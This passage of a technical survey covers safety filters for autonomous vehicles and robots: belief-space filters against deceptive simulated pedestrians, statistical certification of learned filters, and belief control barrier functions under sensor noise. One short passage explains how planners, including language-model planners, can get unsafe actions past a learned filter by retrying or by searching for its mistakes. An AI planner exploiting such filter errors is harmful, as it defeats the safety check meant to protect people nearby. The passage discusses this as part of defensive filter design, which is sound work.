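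The theorem applies here, apart from small errors due to the grid, and the trial results are consistent with it. Zero failures in 1,000 trials would not be enough on their own to rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Even a modest violation of the hypothesis removed the guarantee. The learning-aware policy failed in 33 of 1,000 trials, compared with 37 for the contingency policy. This difference is too small to show that anticipating future learning still made the car safer. The worst-case policy had no failures because it always guarded against the actions that violated the hypothesis.

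### Learned policies in eighteen dimensions

The next study used the full example, in which the physical state has seven variables. The belief has eleven, two for the person's type and nine for possible destinations along the edge of the road. All the policies were neural networks trained with adversarial reinforcement learning, and each had ten seconds to complete the task.

Four kinds of simulated person took part, each in 1,000 trials per policy:

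- A deceptive adversary, trained in the game with beliefs, whose actions the simulator kept within the inferred control bound.
- The same adversary without that restriction, so that it could break the inference hypothesis.
- An adversary trained against a worst-case policy, without any model of the car's beliefs.
- A person who walked to a random destination with some noise in their movements.

A failure means hitting the person or leaving the road. The table gives the failure rate, then the share of trials in which the car completed the task safely. The remaining trials ran out of time.

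| Simulated person | Most likely type | Contingency | Worst case | Learning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, hypothesis enforced | 40.7% / 59.3% | 31.2% / 60.5% | 22.3% / 15.4% | 5.7% / 94.1% |
| Deceptive, hypothesis not enforced | 62.5% / 37.5% | 51.3% / 46.4% | 8.1% / 15.6% | 36.4% / 63.6% |
| Adversary without beliefs | 5.2% / 94.8% | 1.5% / 97.7% | 7.4% / 18.8% | 1.0% / 98.5% |
| Walker with noise | 10.3% / 89.7% | 6.0% / 85.5% | 5.2% / 45.5% | 0.5% / 99.3% |

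In three of the four rows, the learning-aware policy had the fewest failures and completed the task most often. The walker with noise is probably the closest of the four to an ordinary person. Against this walker, the worst-case policy completed fewer than half of its trials, usually because it waited too long. The learning-aware policy completed nearly all of its trials, although one failure in 200 encounters would still be unacceptable on a real road.

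Hu's 2026 paper repeats the first row's results as safe rates of 94.3% and 77.7%, and gives "task completion" rates of 99.8% and 37.6%. The completion rates appear to count every trial that didn't time out, including those that ended in failure. Only 15.4% of the worst-case policy's trials reached the end safely, so it performed even worse than its 37.6% completion rate suggests.

### When the opponent breaks the hypothesis

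When the deceptive adversary could take actions that the car had ruled out (the second row of the table), the learning-aware policy failed in 36.4% of trials and the worst-case policy in 8.1%. Relying on its inference made the car more than four times as likely to fail.

This happens because the policy gains its efficiency by treating space as free if only a type it has ruled out could get there in time. The more the car exploits its beliefs in this way, the less room it leaves for error in them. An adversary without restrictions can first make its true type look unlikely, then act on that type once the car has moved into the space.

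The learning-aware policy still did better than the most-likely-type and contingency policies, which failed in more than half of these trials. It also completed 63.6% of its trials safely, compared with 15.6% for the worst-case policy. But a designer can't weigh these extra completions equally against the extra collisions, because a collision may kill someone, whereas stopping and waiting only loses time.

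How much the result matters depends on how often real people break the hypothesis. If a car met only the two deceptive adversaries in the table, the failure rates imply that the learning-aware policy would be safer as long as fewer than about 37% of encounters were with the unrestricted adversary. But this calculation favours the learning-aware policy, because it uses the worst-case policy's failure rate of 22.3% in the first row. An exact worst-case policy would never have failed from any starting point in its safe set, so even rare violations of the hypothesis would make the learning-aware policy less safe.

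A separate simulation shows that a violation doesn't always lead to a collision. Hu and colleagues gave the car a misleading initial belief, with a probability of 0.92 that the person would not cross and 0.01 for each of the eight other destinations. The car ignored destinations below a threshold of 0.05, so it began by ignoring all eight. When the person started to cross, the probability of one destination on the far side rose enough that the car stopped ignoring it.

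After six seconds, the car had ruled out every destination the person was moving away from. The person then suddenly turned back towards one of them, which made the hypothesis false. The car quickly updated its belief, slowed its approach and got past safely. From the same start, the most-likely-type policy collided after 6.2 seconds and the contingency policy after 6.7. The worst-case policy stopped the car and ran out of time.

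This is a single run, and the contingency policy was at a disadvantage because the version used there never restored a destination it had discarded at the start. The 1,000 trials are better evidence of how often the car recovers, and it failed in more than a third of them.

### Why the worst-case policy also failed

In the first row of the table, the worst-case policy failed in 22.3% of trials, even though the simulator restricted the person to actions the policy was meant to guard against. The exact policy in the five-dimensional study had no such failures.

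The main difference is that the 18-dimensional policies are approximations. Hu and colleagues state that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee when reinforcement learning produces the solution, and the worst-case policy has no guarantee either. Approximation error had already caused the ISAACS controller to fail from 10.4% of truly safe states in a problem with five variables and small disturbances. The crossing has a larger physical state and a much more powerful opponent.

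Two other things may have contributed. A worst-case policy guards against more actions, so its safe set is smaller, and some of the random starting positions may have been outside it, where no theory guarantees safety. The policy can also fail by leaving the road, as happened in the intersection study described below when a worst-case policy swerved too hard to avoid another car.

The learning-aware policy's 5.7% failure rate needs the same explanation. The simulator enforced the inference hypothesis in those trials, so an unexpected action from a discarded type can't have caused the failures.

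The table also shows that the adversaries were imperfect. The worst-case policy failed in 22.3% of trials against the restricted adversary but in only 8.1% against the unrestricted one, whereas an ideal adversary would never do worse with more actions available. The worst-case policy failed in only 7.4% of trials against the adversary trained specifically to beat a policy of its kind. A better-trained adversary might find more failures in any of these policies, so none of the rates is an upper limit. Hu's 2026 paper addresses how to certify a learned filter statistically.

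### A neural predictor at an intersection

The last study replaced Bayes' rule with a neural network called Motion Transformer, which takes the last 1.1 seconds of a traffic scene and predicts 64 possible paths for another vehicle over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. Hu and colleagues trained it on recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and used it in a simulated intersection, where the robot's car had to get past an oncoming one.

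Each of the predictor's 64 paths serves as a type for as long as the prediction lasts, so there is no fixed list of types such as "pedestrian" and "Segway rider". For each path, the filter works out the acceleration and steering angle that the other driver would need to follow it. Together with the path's probability, that makes three numbers per path, or 64 × 3 = 192 for the belief. Adding the eight physical variables gives a state with 200 dimensions.

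The inferred control bound allows deviations from each path of up to 2 metres per second squared in acceleration and 0.1 radians in steering. It leaves out paths with a probability below 0.05. A car in the simulation can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared and steer up to 0.5 radians either way, so if the predictor is confident in a single path, the bound covers at most 8% of what the other driver could physically do.

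The learning dynamics here are how the predictions change when the network runs again with new observations. No formula describes these changes, but the training only needs to run the network at every step. The adversary learned to use small departures from the predicted action to change the predictions sharply within a short time, steering them towards paths that would intercept the robot.

Deception Game compared the learning-aware policy with a worst-case policy and with a standard planner that replanned at every step using the latest predictions. In the main example, the oncoming car suddenly turned left. The learning-aware car had anticipated this possibility after 0.3 seconds and was driving more slowly, so it had room to pass when the other car slowed down to block it. The worst-case policy also got through, but with more violent manoeuvres. The replanning car crashed. Its predictions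 were always up to date, but each plan assumed they would not change.

In two other examples with different starting positions, the learning-aware policy reached its target both times, while the worst-case policy left the road and the replanning policy crashed. When the other vehicle repeated a recorded human drive, all three policies succeeded, and the replanning policy stayed closest to what the human driver in the recording had done. Frequent replanning may be good enough when the other driver isn't hostile.

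Hu and colleagues also added a third vehicle to some of the runs. The robot treated whichever of the other two cars was closer as its only adversary. This keeps the computation manageable, but it has the weakness already noted for filters that handle obstacles one at a time.

These runs show that the method can work with a modern predictor, but they don't provide a failure rate. They all use one intersection, with a target and a failure set that the team defined by hand, and the simulator gives the robot the exact state of every vehicle. A real car would have to estimate those states from cameras and other sensors, a problem Hu and colleagues leave to future work.

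## Certifying a learned filter when its inference can fail

The guarantee in *Deception Game* holds only if the value function is exact and the person behaves as the inference hypothesis assumes. Neither condition is assured in the 18-dimensional version of the filter. In 2026, Hu proposed a way to certify that version without assuming that the networks or the inference are correct. The resulting statistical certificate uses simulated runs to put an upper bound on how often the car fails over many encounters.

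### From a count of failures to a bound

The method builds on one for learned safety value functions from *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023). Lin and Bansal pick a cutoff δ and treat every state with a learned value of at least δ as safe. To test this, they sample N starting states at random from this set, simulate the learned policy from each one, and count the number of runs k that fail.

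If the true failure rate were p, the probability of seeing k failures or fewer would be

Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N runs fail. This sum gets smaller as p grows. The designer therefore chooses a small number β, finds the failure rate ε at which the sum equals β, and certifies that the true rate is at most ε. The claim is false only if the sample was unusually lucky, which happens with a probability of at most β.

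For example, a policy that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 runs without a failure. So 100 clean runs certify a failure rate of at most 3% with 95% confidence. With 20,000 clean runs, a designer could certify a rate of at most 0.058% with β as low as 1 in 100,000.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for bounding the error of any predictor, gives the same bound by ranking the runs. Score each run by its smallest safety margin, so that failures have negative scores. If the next run comes from the same source as the first N, a condition statisticians call exchangeability, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. If k of the first N runs failed, a new failure would have to be among the k + 1 lowest scores, so its probability is at most (k + 1)/(N + 1). This figure is an average over all the samples the designer might have taken,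 whereas the binomial sum gives a bound for the sample actually taken. Both require exchangeability.

Lin and Bansal's earlier method could certify only a set in which no sampled run had failed, so a few bad states could force the designer to give up a large region. In a simulation of three vehicles avoiding one another, accepting some failures lowered the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% and raised the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81. However, certification does not improve a poor filter. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, they could not certify any region at 99.99% until they retrained the network on simulated outcomes.

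### One cutoff for two kinds of failure

In Lin and Bansal's examples, nobody's intentions are hidden. Hu first applies their method unchanged to the car and the person crossing the road, with the car's belief as part of the starting state. The person follows one fixed policy, trained by reinforcement learning to cause failures, and each run lasts ten seconds.

With δ at 0.1 and β at 1 in 100,000, this direct method failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, an observed failure rate of 2.19%. The certified safety level is 97.34%.

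In 475 of the runs, the person did something the car had ruled out, and 338 of those runs (71%) ended in failure. In the other 19,525 runs, where the inference held throughout, only 100 (0.5%) ended in failure. Most failures therefore occurred in runs where the inference was wrong, but the direct method counts all failures together, and its only remedy is to raise δ.

Raising δ removes the states with the lowest learned values. But those values rest on the assumption that the inference hypothesis holds, so a state can have a high value even if the car is about to misjudge the person. Suppose the values of the starting states are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inference fails from 5% of the starts at every value. Raising δ from 0 to 0.5 would then discard half of the starts, but inference would still fail from 5% of those that remain.

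In Hu's simulation the cutoff had only a weak effect. Raising δ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the certified level only to 98.7%. More runs wouldn't have helped much either, since the certified level can't be expected to exceed the 97.8% of runs that were actually safe.

### The trusted inference region

Hu's alternative is to remove the starts from which inference is likely to fail and keep the rest. An inference score h(z) rates each starting state z, where z includes the car's belief, and a score of zero or more means that the inference should be reliable from there. The trusted inference region contains the states that pass both checks:

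V(z) ≥ δ and h(z) ≥ 0

Hu trained a classifier to produce the score, though it could also come from the confidence that a modern motion predictor outputs with its predictions. The training data were a million random starting states, each simulated to see whether the person's actions stayed within the inferred control bound for the whole run. The classifier learned to predict this from the starting state alone. On a separate set of 200,000 starting states, it rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%.

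Hu calls the new procedure the Joint Inference-Safety Test. It samples starting states from the trusted inference region, otherwise proceeds as before, and counts every failure, whatever its cause. The bound therefore holds even if the classifier is wrong. If the classifier accepts many bad starting states, more runs fail and the certified level falls.

| | Direct method | Joint Inference-Safety Test |
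|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Failures | 438 | 107 |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |
| Failures with correct inference | 100 | 6 |
| Certified safety level | 97.34% | 99.21% |

The last two rows of failures are odd because the classifier is meant to remove inference failures, so the failures with correct inference should have stayed at around 100. They fell to 6, a much steeper drop than in the failures the classifier was built to predict. Probably the starts that are hard for the inference, such as those with the person already close to the car, are also hard for the learned filter, and the classifier has learned to recognise difficult starts in general. A classifier trained to predict collisions instead might then do as well or better, but Hu compares the new test only with the direct method.

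### What happens to a rejected start

The direct certificate covers every starting state with a value of at least 0.1, while the new one leaves out those that the classifier rejects. The rise from 97.34% to 99.21% therefore doesn't mean that the filter became safer from the same states.

By a rough calculation, if the classifier rejected 4.67% of the direct method's 20,000 starts, it would remove about 930. The remaining 19,070 would produce about 102 failures at the new failure rate, so the other 336 failures would come from the rejected starts, more than a third of which would end in failure.

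When a start fails the check, the system can refuse to use the belief-space filter, which in assisted driving means handing control back to the human. It can also switch to a more conservative filter, if one is available and certified safe in that state. Hu measures how often the system rejects a start, but not how well the human or the second filter then performs.

To compare the methods fairly, one should set both to the same safety level and count the starts each rejects. The direct method needs a much higher δ to reach the new test's level, and Hu finds that it then rejects far more starts. The new test's rejection rate stays close to the rate at which the classifier predicts inference failures. This is good evidence that the approach makes the filter more permissive.

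The 99.21% is also an average over the region, so there could be a small cluster of starts from which the car always hits the person, as long as it made up less than 0.79% of the sampled starts. If such starts were more common on real roads than in the sample, the real failure rate would be higher.

The standard procedure checks the region only once, at the start of an encounter, and the certificate covers the next ten seconds. For longer encounters, Hu suggests repeating the check. If the bound held for each ten-second stretch, the total risk over a minute could reach 6 × 0.79%, or 4.7%. But the bound may not hold for later stretches, because the states the car reaches after ten seconds are not a random sample from the region.

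### One fixed opponent

The opponent in these simulations approximates a worst-case adversary, but the certificate holds only for encounters with that opponent. Hu acknowledges this and argues that a less aggressive person would typically not cause more failures than this opponent does.

The trials in *Deception Game* partly support the argument. The learning-aware policy failed far less often against the walker with noise than against the deceptive adversary. But the contingency policy failed four times as often against the walker as against the adversary trained without a model of the car's beliefs, so an opponent trained to cause collisions doesn't always cause the most.

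A more capable adversary is a bigger concern. The opponent in Hu's runs broke the inference hypothesis only 2.4% of the time. In *Deception Game*, an adversary that was free to break it made the learning-aware policy fail in 36.4% of trials. Those trials started from different states, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the certified level depends heavily on which adversary the designer trains.

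The classifier has the same dependence. It predicts from the starting state whether this particular opponent will do something the car has ruled out, and it can learn this because the opponent's policy never changes. An opponent with a different policy could do something the car has ruled out even from starting states where the classifier predicts that this won't happen.

### A different task policy

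The simulations also keep the task policy fixed, which is a drawback because a safety filter is meant to let engineers replace the controller without repeating the safety argument. Wan and colleagues object that a certificate calibrated on runs of one task policy doesn't by itself apply to other policies, and they cite Hu's certificate as an example.

Suppose a learned filter lets through 1% of the dangerous actions that a task policy proposes. A cautious policy that proposes one dangerous action every ten runs would fail in about 0.1% of runs. A bold policy that proposes twenty in every run would fail in 18% of runs with the same filter. A failure rate certified with the cautious policy therefore wouldn't hold for the bold one.

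Retries make this worse. Wan and colleagues describe a filter that tests each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5% of the time. Many planners, including those that use language models, keep proposing actions until one passes. If every proposal is unsafe and the test's errors are independent, the probability that one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

after ten tries, and 0.92 after fifty. The planner doesn't have to be malicious for this to happen.

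The 40% figure assumes that the test's errors are independent. If the test makes the same mistake on all ten proposals or on none, retrying adds no risk and the probability stays at 5%. If no two mistakes occur together, it rises to 50%. A designer who knows nothing about how the errors are related has to assume 50%.

Hu's filter gets one proposal per step and switches to the fallback policy if that proposal fails, so it doesn't allow retries. But a planner can have the same effect as retrying without resubmitting anything. SHARP's planner runs a copy of the filter inside its predictions and searches for actions that the filter will permit. With a learned filter, this search could favour actions that the filter permits by mistake.

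The simplest answer to the objection is to repeat the certification for each new task policy. That requires 20,000 simulated runs and retraining the classifier, because the task policy affects how people behave and therefore when the inference fails. An engineer who updates the software a few times a year can do this. It doesn't work for a human driver, or for a policy that keeps learning after certification.

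### Certifying every permitted action at once

Wan and colleagues' own answer is to certify the filter's whole set of permitted actions. At each step, the filter commits to a set Â before it sees the next proposal, and executes a proposal only if it is in Â. Their Theorem 1 states that, over all possible task policies,

highest probability of executing an unsafe proposal = probability that Â contains an unsafe action

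Here "unsafe" means that the action isn't known to keep the system out of failure with its fallback still available.

The proof takes two steps. If the system executes an unsafe proposal, Â must have contained it. Conversely, whenever Â contains an unsafe action, some task policy will pick it. The retry example fails this standard because a 5% error rate per action leaves a 40% chance that a set of ten contains at least one mistake.

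The theorem's second part adds up the risk over a whole run. If αₜ bounds the probability that the set contains an unsafe action at step t, and η is the probability that the design-time safety argument for the system and its fallback is wrong, then

probability of failure ≤ Σ αₜ + η

for every task policy, even one that engineers replace halfway through a run. The task policy must have no way of reaching the actuators except through the filter. It must also have no means of loosening the check, for example by reporting high confidence in its proposal. The sum can be demanding. A ten-second run with ten decisions per second has 100 steps, so a total risk of 1% leaves at most 0.01% for each step.

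Wan and colleagues avoid adding up the risk from each step by separating estimation from the safety check. The filter first computes a set of states that contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. It then permits only actions that are safe in every state in that set. This check involves no statistics, so the total risk is at most Γ + η. The set has to cover all the variables together, because thirteen separate 95% intervals with independent errors would all be correct only 51% of the time.

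This works well when the uncertainty comes from sensor noise, which behaves the same way whatever the task policy does. A person's intentions are harder to handle, because the guarantee holds for every task policy only if the probability of wrongly ruling out the person's type stays below Γ however the car drives and the person responds. A deceptive person can defeat any rule for discarding types, and without such a rule only the worst-case filter is left. Certifying the whole set makes the guarantee independent of the task policy, but the guarantee still relies on the inference, and it is still subject to the limit that the same authors prove on what any filter can do when situations look alike.

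### When people react to the robot

Hu also assumes that the robot's and the person's actions don't change the distribution of interactions. The simulated runs already include the opponent's reactions to the car, since both move in the same simulation. The assumption matters when real encounters differ from the simulated ones (a distribution shift), for instance because people learn that the new car always brakes and start stepping out in front of it.

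Certification can itself create a related problem, because calibrating a filter changes how the robot drives. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) first use conformal prediction to decide when their filter should override the task policy. Because the new switching rule may lead the system to states that were rare in the calibration data, they then run the finished system from new starting states and certify it on those complete runs. This deals with the shift that the filter causes, but again only for one task policy.

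Two groups have studied the shift caused by other people's reactions, and Hu cites both as a way to extend the method. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) have a robot predict the paths of other agents and keep a margin around each prediction. They calibrate the margins, let the robot drive with them, collect new data on how the other agents respond, and recalibrate until the margins settle.

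In simulations with two agents, a single calibration made the robot too cautious. It never collided, but it reached its goal in only 90.5% of trials, partly because the agents got stuck waiting for each other. Repeated calibration, with the predictor retrained each time, raised this to 97%. With three agents, the single calibration erred in the other direction, and the other agents were outside their predicted regions 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration reduced this to 7.1%. So a designer can't tell in advance whether ignoring people's reactions will make a robot too cautious or too bold.

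Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies once the margins have settled, which doesn't always happen. In the three-agent case, a version that didn't retrain the predictor met the stopping rule after four rounds, but the margins began to change again when the team let it continue.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, give a guarantee for every round. They start with a margin r that is large enough to be safe and measure the margin q that the current policy turns out to need. Before changing the policy, they add an allowance for how much the change could alter other people's paths. The allowance depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin, so they bound it by κ times the change in the margin. When q is smaller than r, this gives

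new r = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

In a simulation with drones, r started at 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 = 3.82 metres, and after a few more rounds it settled at about 1 metre. The convergence proof requires κ to be below one third, so it doesn't cover this case, but the guarantee for each round does.

They also simulated a pedestrian who moves away from an approaching car, with a predictor that ignores this reaction. A single calibration gave a margin of 0.54 metres, and the pedestrian almost never stayed within it for the whole run. With the allowance, the margin settled at about 0.78 metres and held in at least 90% of runs, as intended. The smaller margin did not necessarily lead to collisions, because the pedestrian left the predicted region by moving out of the car's way.

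The allowance requires a known limit on how strongly people react, and it assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in people's paths. A pedestrian deciding whether to cross may not fit this assumption, since braking slightly earlier can lead them to step out instead of waiting. Both groups also certify margins around predicted paths. Nobody has yet combined either method with a belief-space filter, which would have to account for how people react to its sudden overrides.

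Another approach is to adjust the filter while the robot is running. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) compare the filter's predicted safety value at each step with the value it computes after the next observation. If the predictions are too optimistic too often, the filter increases its allowance for error and so requires a higher value before it lets the task policy act. In the long run, the predictions are too high by more than the current allowance on at most a fraction α of steps, where the designer chooses α. This holds even if the task policy or the people change.

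A long-run average is a weak guarantee for a road crossing. The bound on the gap between the actual error rate and α is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so it is loose early on. With α at 10% and a typical adaptation rate of 0.05, it still allows an error rate of 29% over the first 100 steps, which is ten seconds at ten decisions per second. The errors can also occur in a row when the person is closest. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. It applies to the learned value rather than to actual collisions, and it doesn't certify the fallback policy.

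### Handing over to a worst-case filter

Where the inference can't be trusted, Hu recommends a layered design in which the robot falls back on a conservative filter that doesn't use beliefs. If that filter is exact, its guarantee covers every task policy and every opponent within the assumed physical limits, which addresses most of the objections.

The benefit is smaller when the fallback is learned. In *Deception Game*, the learned worst-case policy failed in 22.3% of trials against the deceptive adversary. If it failed as often from the 4.67% of starts that the classifier rejects, those starts would add about 1.0 percentage point to the overall failure rate, twice as much as all the accepted starts together, so a designer would have to certify the fallback too.

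Switching to the worst-case filter may also come too late. At the start of an encounter, the car can often still stop or wait, so the worst-case filter has a safe action. Later, the car may be in a gap that is safe only if its inference is right, and the worst-case filter may have no safe action left. A designer could prevent this by letting the car enter only states from which the worst-case fallback still works, but the car would then be no freer than under the worst-case filter alone.

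## Noisy sensors: filters defined over beliefs about physical state

In *Deception Game*, the car was unsure what the other person intended, but the simulator gave it the exact position of everyone in view. Real sensors are less accurate, so a robot may be unsure of its own position or its distance from a wall. Its belief then has to cover physical quantities such as position and speed. Most filters for this situation are control barrier function filters.

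### A fixed allowance for error

A control barrier function h is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. In its simplest form, the filter permits an action only if

rate of change of h ≥ −h

Suppose a drone that can change its speed instantly is flying towards a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. The drone may then approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1 metre away, and at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. It slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the wall.

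This works only if the drone knows its distance. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds an allowance for error in the estimate. If the estimated distance could be wrong by up to 0.3 metres, a drone that seems to be 1 metre away may approach at no more than 0.7 metres per second. A designer who knows how fast the drone needs to go can also calculate the largest error it can tolerate. Dean and colleagues use this calculation to guide the collection of training data for learned perception systems, and test the filter on a simulated Segway.

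The allowance depends on how wrong a single measurement can be. It doesn't shrink as measurements accumulate, and the look-ahead also keeps it fixed, which is the static-information assumption applied to a sensor.

### A margin that shrinks with each reading

Suppose a robot is driving alongside a wall and is unsure of its sideways position, which stays fixed. Its belief is a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each reading has independent noise with a variance of 1. Bayes' rule then gives

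1 / new variance = 1 / old variance + 1 / noise variance

To be 99% sure of not touching the wall, the robot has to keep its estimated position at least 2.33 standard deviations from it. After four readings the variance is 0.2, so the margin falls from 2.33 to 2.33 × √0.2 = 1.04. A filter with a fixed margin would still require 2.33.

| Readings | Variance | 99% margin | Chance of being past the wall if all readings share an error of 1 |
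|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 70% |

The variance doesn't depend on the values of the readings, so a look-ahead can include the smaller margin before the robot takes them, but it can't predict where the estimate will move. If the estimate is now 2 units from the wall, there is an 86% chance that it will be at least 1.04 units away after four readings. A robot that will get those readings before it reaches the wall can therefore set off now, as long as it can still stop in the other 14% of cases.

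The margin shrinks less if the robot drifts. If drift between readings adds 0.5 to the variance, each reading reduces the variance from 1 to 0.5 and the drift then raises it back to 1, so the margin never falls below 1.64.

The last column of the table shows what happens when the readings aren't independent. A camera mounted at a slight angle, for example, might make the wall look one unit further away in every image. The filter reduces its margin as if the errors were cancelling out, while the estimate moves closer to the wrong value. After nine readings, a robot at the edge of its margin is more likely than not to have hit the wall. A fixed allowance of 1 would cover this error however many readings the robot took. Dean and colleagues' design therefore suits learned perception, where the same scene tends to produce the same mistake.

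An attacker who tampers with a camera's images can create such an error on purpose. GUARDIAN, a safety filter proposed in 2026, is intended for robots whose perception is under attack. Agreement between readings is then weak evidence that they are correct, because the attacker may have altered all of them.

### A barrier over the belief

When the errors are random and the robot has a good model of them, a filter can use the shrinking margin. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, make the barrier a function of the belief. They use an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that describes the robot's state by a mean and a covariance matrix, which holds the variances and how the errors are related. For the drone and the wall, the barrier is

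h(b) = (distance from the mean position to the wall) − k × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the position and k depends on the accepted risk, with k = 2.33 for a risk of 1%. This h is a risk measure called value at risk. It gives the distance that the drone exceeds with a probability of 99%, so it is zero or more exactly when the risk of being past the wall is at most 1%.

The condition on each action has the same form as before, but the belief now changes along with the position. Between readings, the mean moves with the drone, and wind and other disturbances increase σ. Suppose the mean is 1 metre from the wall, σ is 0.3 metres, and the variance grows by 0.02 square metres per second. Then h is 1 − 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.30, and the margin of 2.33σ is widening by about 0.08 metres per second. The drone may approach at up to 0.30 − 0.08 = 0.22 metres per second, compared with 1 metre per second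 if it treated its estimate as exact.

For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, describing the belief takes 90 numbers, far too many for a grid. But the filter only has to search over the four rotor commands, so it can run up to a thousand times a second.

### What the next reading can do

A new reading changes the belief in a single jump. Vahs and colleagues calculate the probability that this jump takes the belief out of the safe set. In their example, the belief has a variance of 0.3 before the reading, the sensor noise has a variance of 0.1, and the accepted risk is 1%.

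If the belief is at the edge of the safe set, the mean is 1.27 units from the wall. The reading reduces the variance to 0.075 and the required margin to 0.64, so the mean can move up to 0.64 units towards the wall before the belief leaves the safe set. The move is random, with a standard deviation of 0.47, and has a 9% chance of exceeding this limit.

The reading leaves the drone with room to spare in 91% of cases and puts the belief outside the safe set in the other 9%. The average risk is still 1%, because a reading only shows which case the drone is in. When the belief is outside the safe set, the barrier condition moves it back towards the set, but the risk stays above 1% until it gets there.

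To make this rarer, Vahs and colleagues shrink the safe set in advance. In this example, reducing the 9% to 1% means staying another 0.47 units from the wall, or 1.74 in total. The filter therefore anticipates the next reading, but only to add caution. It never permits an action because a later reading will probably make that action safe, so the robot beside the wall would have to wait until its margin had shrunk.

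A robot could wait forever, like the car on the two-sided road, if it could get better readings only by going somewhere the filter blocks.

Vahs and colleagues simulated 100 runs in which a wheeled robot had to drive around an obstacle. A barrier filter that assumed continuous measurements had three collisions. A predictive controller that planned 40 steps ahead also had three, because it sometimes found no solution and had to relax its safety limit. The belief barrier had one collision, and none when it used the smaller safe set. The predictive controller reached the goal faster, in 3.35 seconds compared with 4.16, but each of its decisions took about 200 times as much computation.

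They also flew a small quadrotor along a corridor with a 5% risk limit, changing the sensor's noise and update rate during the flight. With the belief filter, all 20 flights were free of collisions, while a barrier filter that treated the state estimate as exact did not keep the drone safe. The belief filter never let the drone through the narrow gap on one side of an obstacle. The drone stopped in front of the obstacle and took 5 to 10 seconds to get round the other side.

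In another flight, the drone could measure only its velocity, so its uncertainty about its position kept growing. A person with a gamepad tried to steer it out of a box-shaped region. The filter kept the drone inside but moved it closer and closer to the centre. In a long enough flight, the margins from opposite walls would have met, and no position would have counted as safe. The filter cannot send the drone to find a better signal.

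### Beliefs with more than one peak

A bell curve poorly describes the position of a robot that could be in either of two rooms, because its mean may lie in the wall between them. Vahs and Tumova (2023), in *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces*, use a particle filter, which represents the belief as thousands of sample positions called particles. Between readings, each particle moves as the robot would from that position. When a reading arrives, the estimator draws a new set of particles, and those that fit the reading are more likely to be drawn.

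The risk measure is conditional value at risk, the average over the worst part of the belief. Suppose there are ten particles, and the two closest to a forbidden area are at distances of −0.6 and 0.2 metres, where a negative distance means inside. The average of the worst fifth is (−0.6 + 0.2) / 2 = −0.2, so the belief is unsafe. A rule that required only 80% of the particles to be outside would accept it, because nine of the ten are outside, no matter how far inside the other one was.

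Particles are only a sample, so this average can be too optimistic. In a test where the true value was known, the plain average from 100 particles was too high every time. Vahs and Tumova therefore use a lower bound that falls below the true value with a chosen probability. The bound was below the true value in every test, by 0.18 on average with 100 particles and by 0.015 with 5,000.

A comparison of filters used 100 simulated runs in which the belief started with two peaks. A filter that used the mean position had 46 collisions, and one that used the most likely particle had 42. A filter that allowed for an error ball around the mean had none, but kept an average distance of 2.45 metres from the forbidden area. The proposed filter, which averages over the worst part of the belief, also had no collisions when it used the worst 5%, and kept 1.71 metres away. When it used the worst 20%, it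 had two collisions and kept 0.95 metres away.

The proof assumes that a reading never takes the belief out of the safe set. Vahs and Tumova argue that only extreme outliers could do so. But in the earlier bell-curve example, when the belief was at the edge of the safe set, ordinary sensor noise took it out up to 9% of the time. The risk measure is different here, but the same problem is likely to arise whenever the task policy pushes the robot to the edge.

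Later work, including Han, Vahs and Tumova's *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025), has extended belief barriers to surroundings that change. *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) considers beliefs about both the number of objects and their locations.

### Planning over every possible reading

The standard model for acting without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each observation given the state, and a reward. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the observations but never the state, so its policy maps beliefs to actions. The two-sided road is a small POMDP in which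 the hidden part of the state is the person's side.

An exact solution accounts fully for future learning because it considers every observation that could follow every action. The tree of actions and observations quickly becomes too large to search in full, as SHARP's would, so practical solvers sample a small part of it.

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) point out in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* that avoiding a collision requires decisions many times a second, while gathering information requires planning far ahead. A tree search has to use one time step for both. In one of their simulations, a solver with a one-second step reached the goal in 90% of runs but stayed safe in only 35%. With a step of 0.1 seconds, it reached the goal in 66% and stayed safe in 79%.

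### Separate controllers for learning and safety

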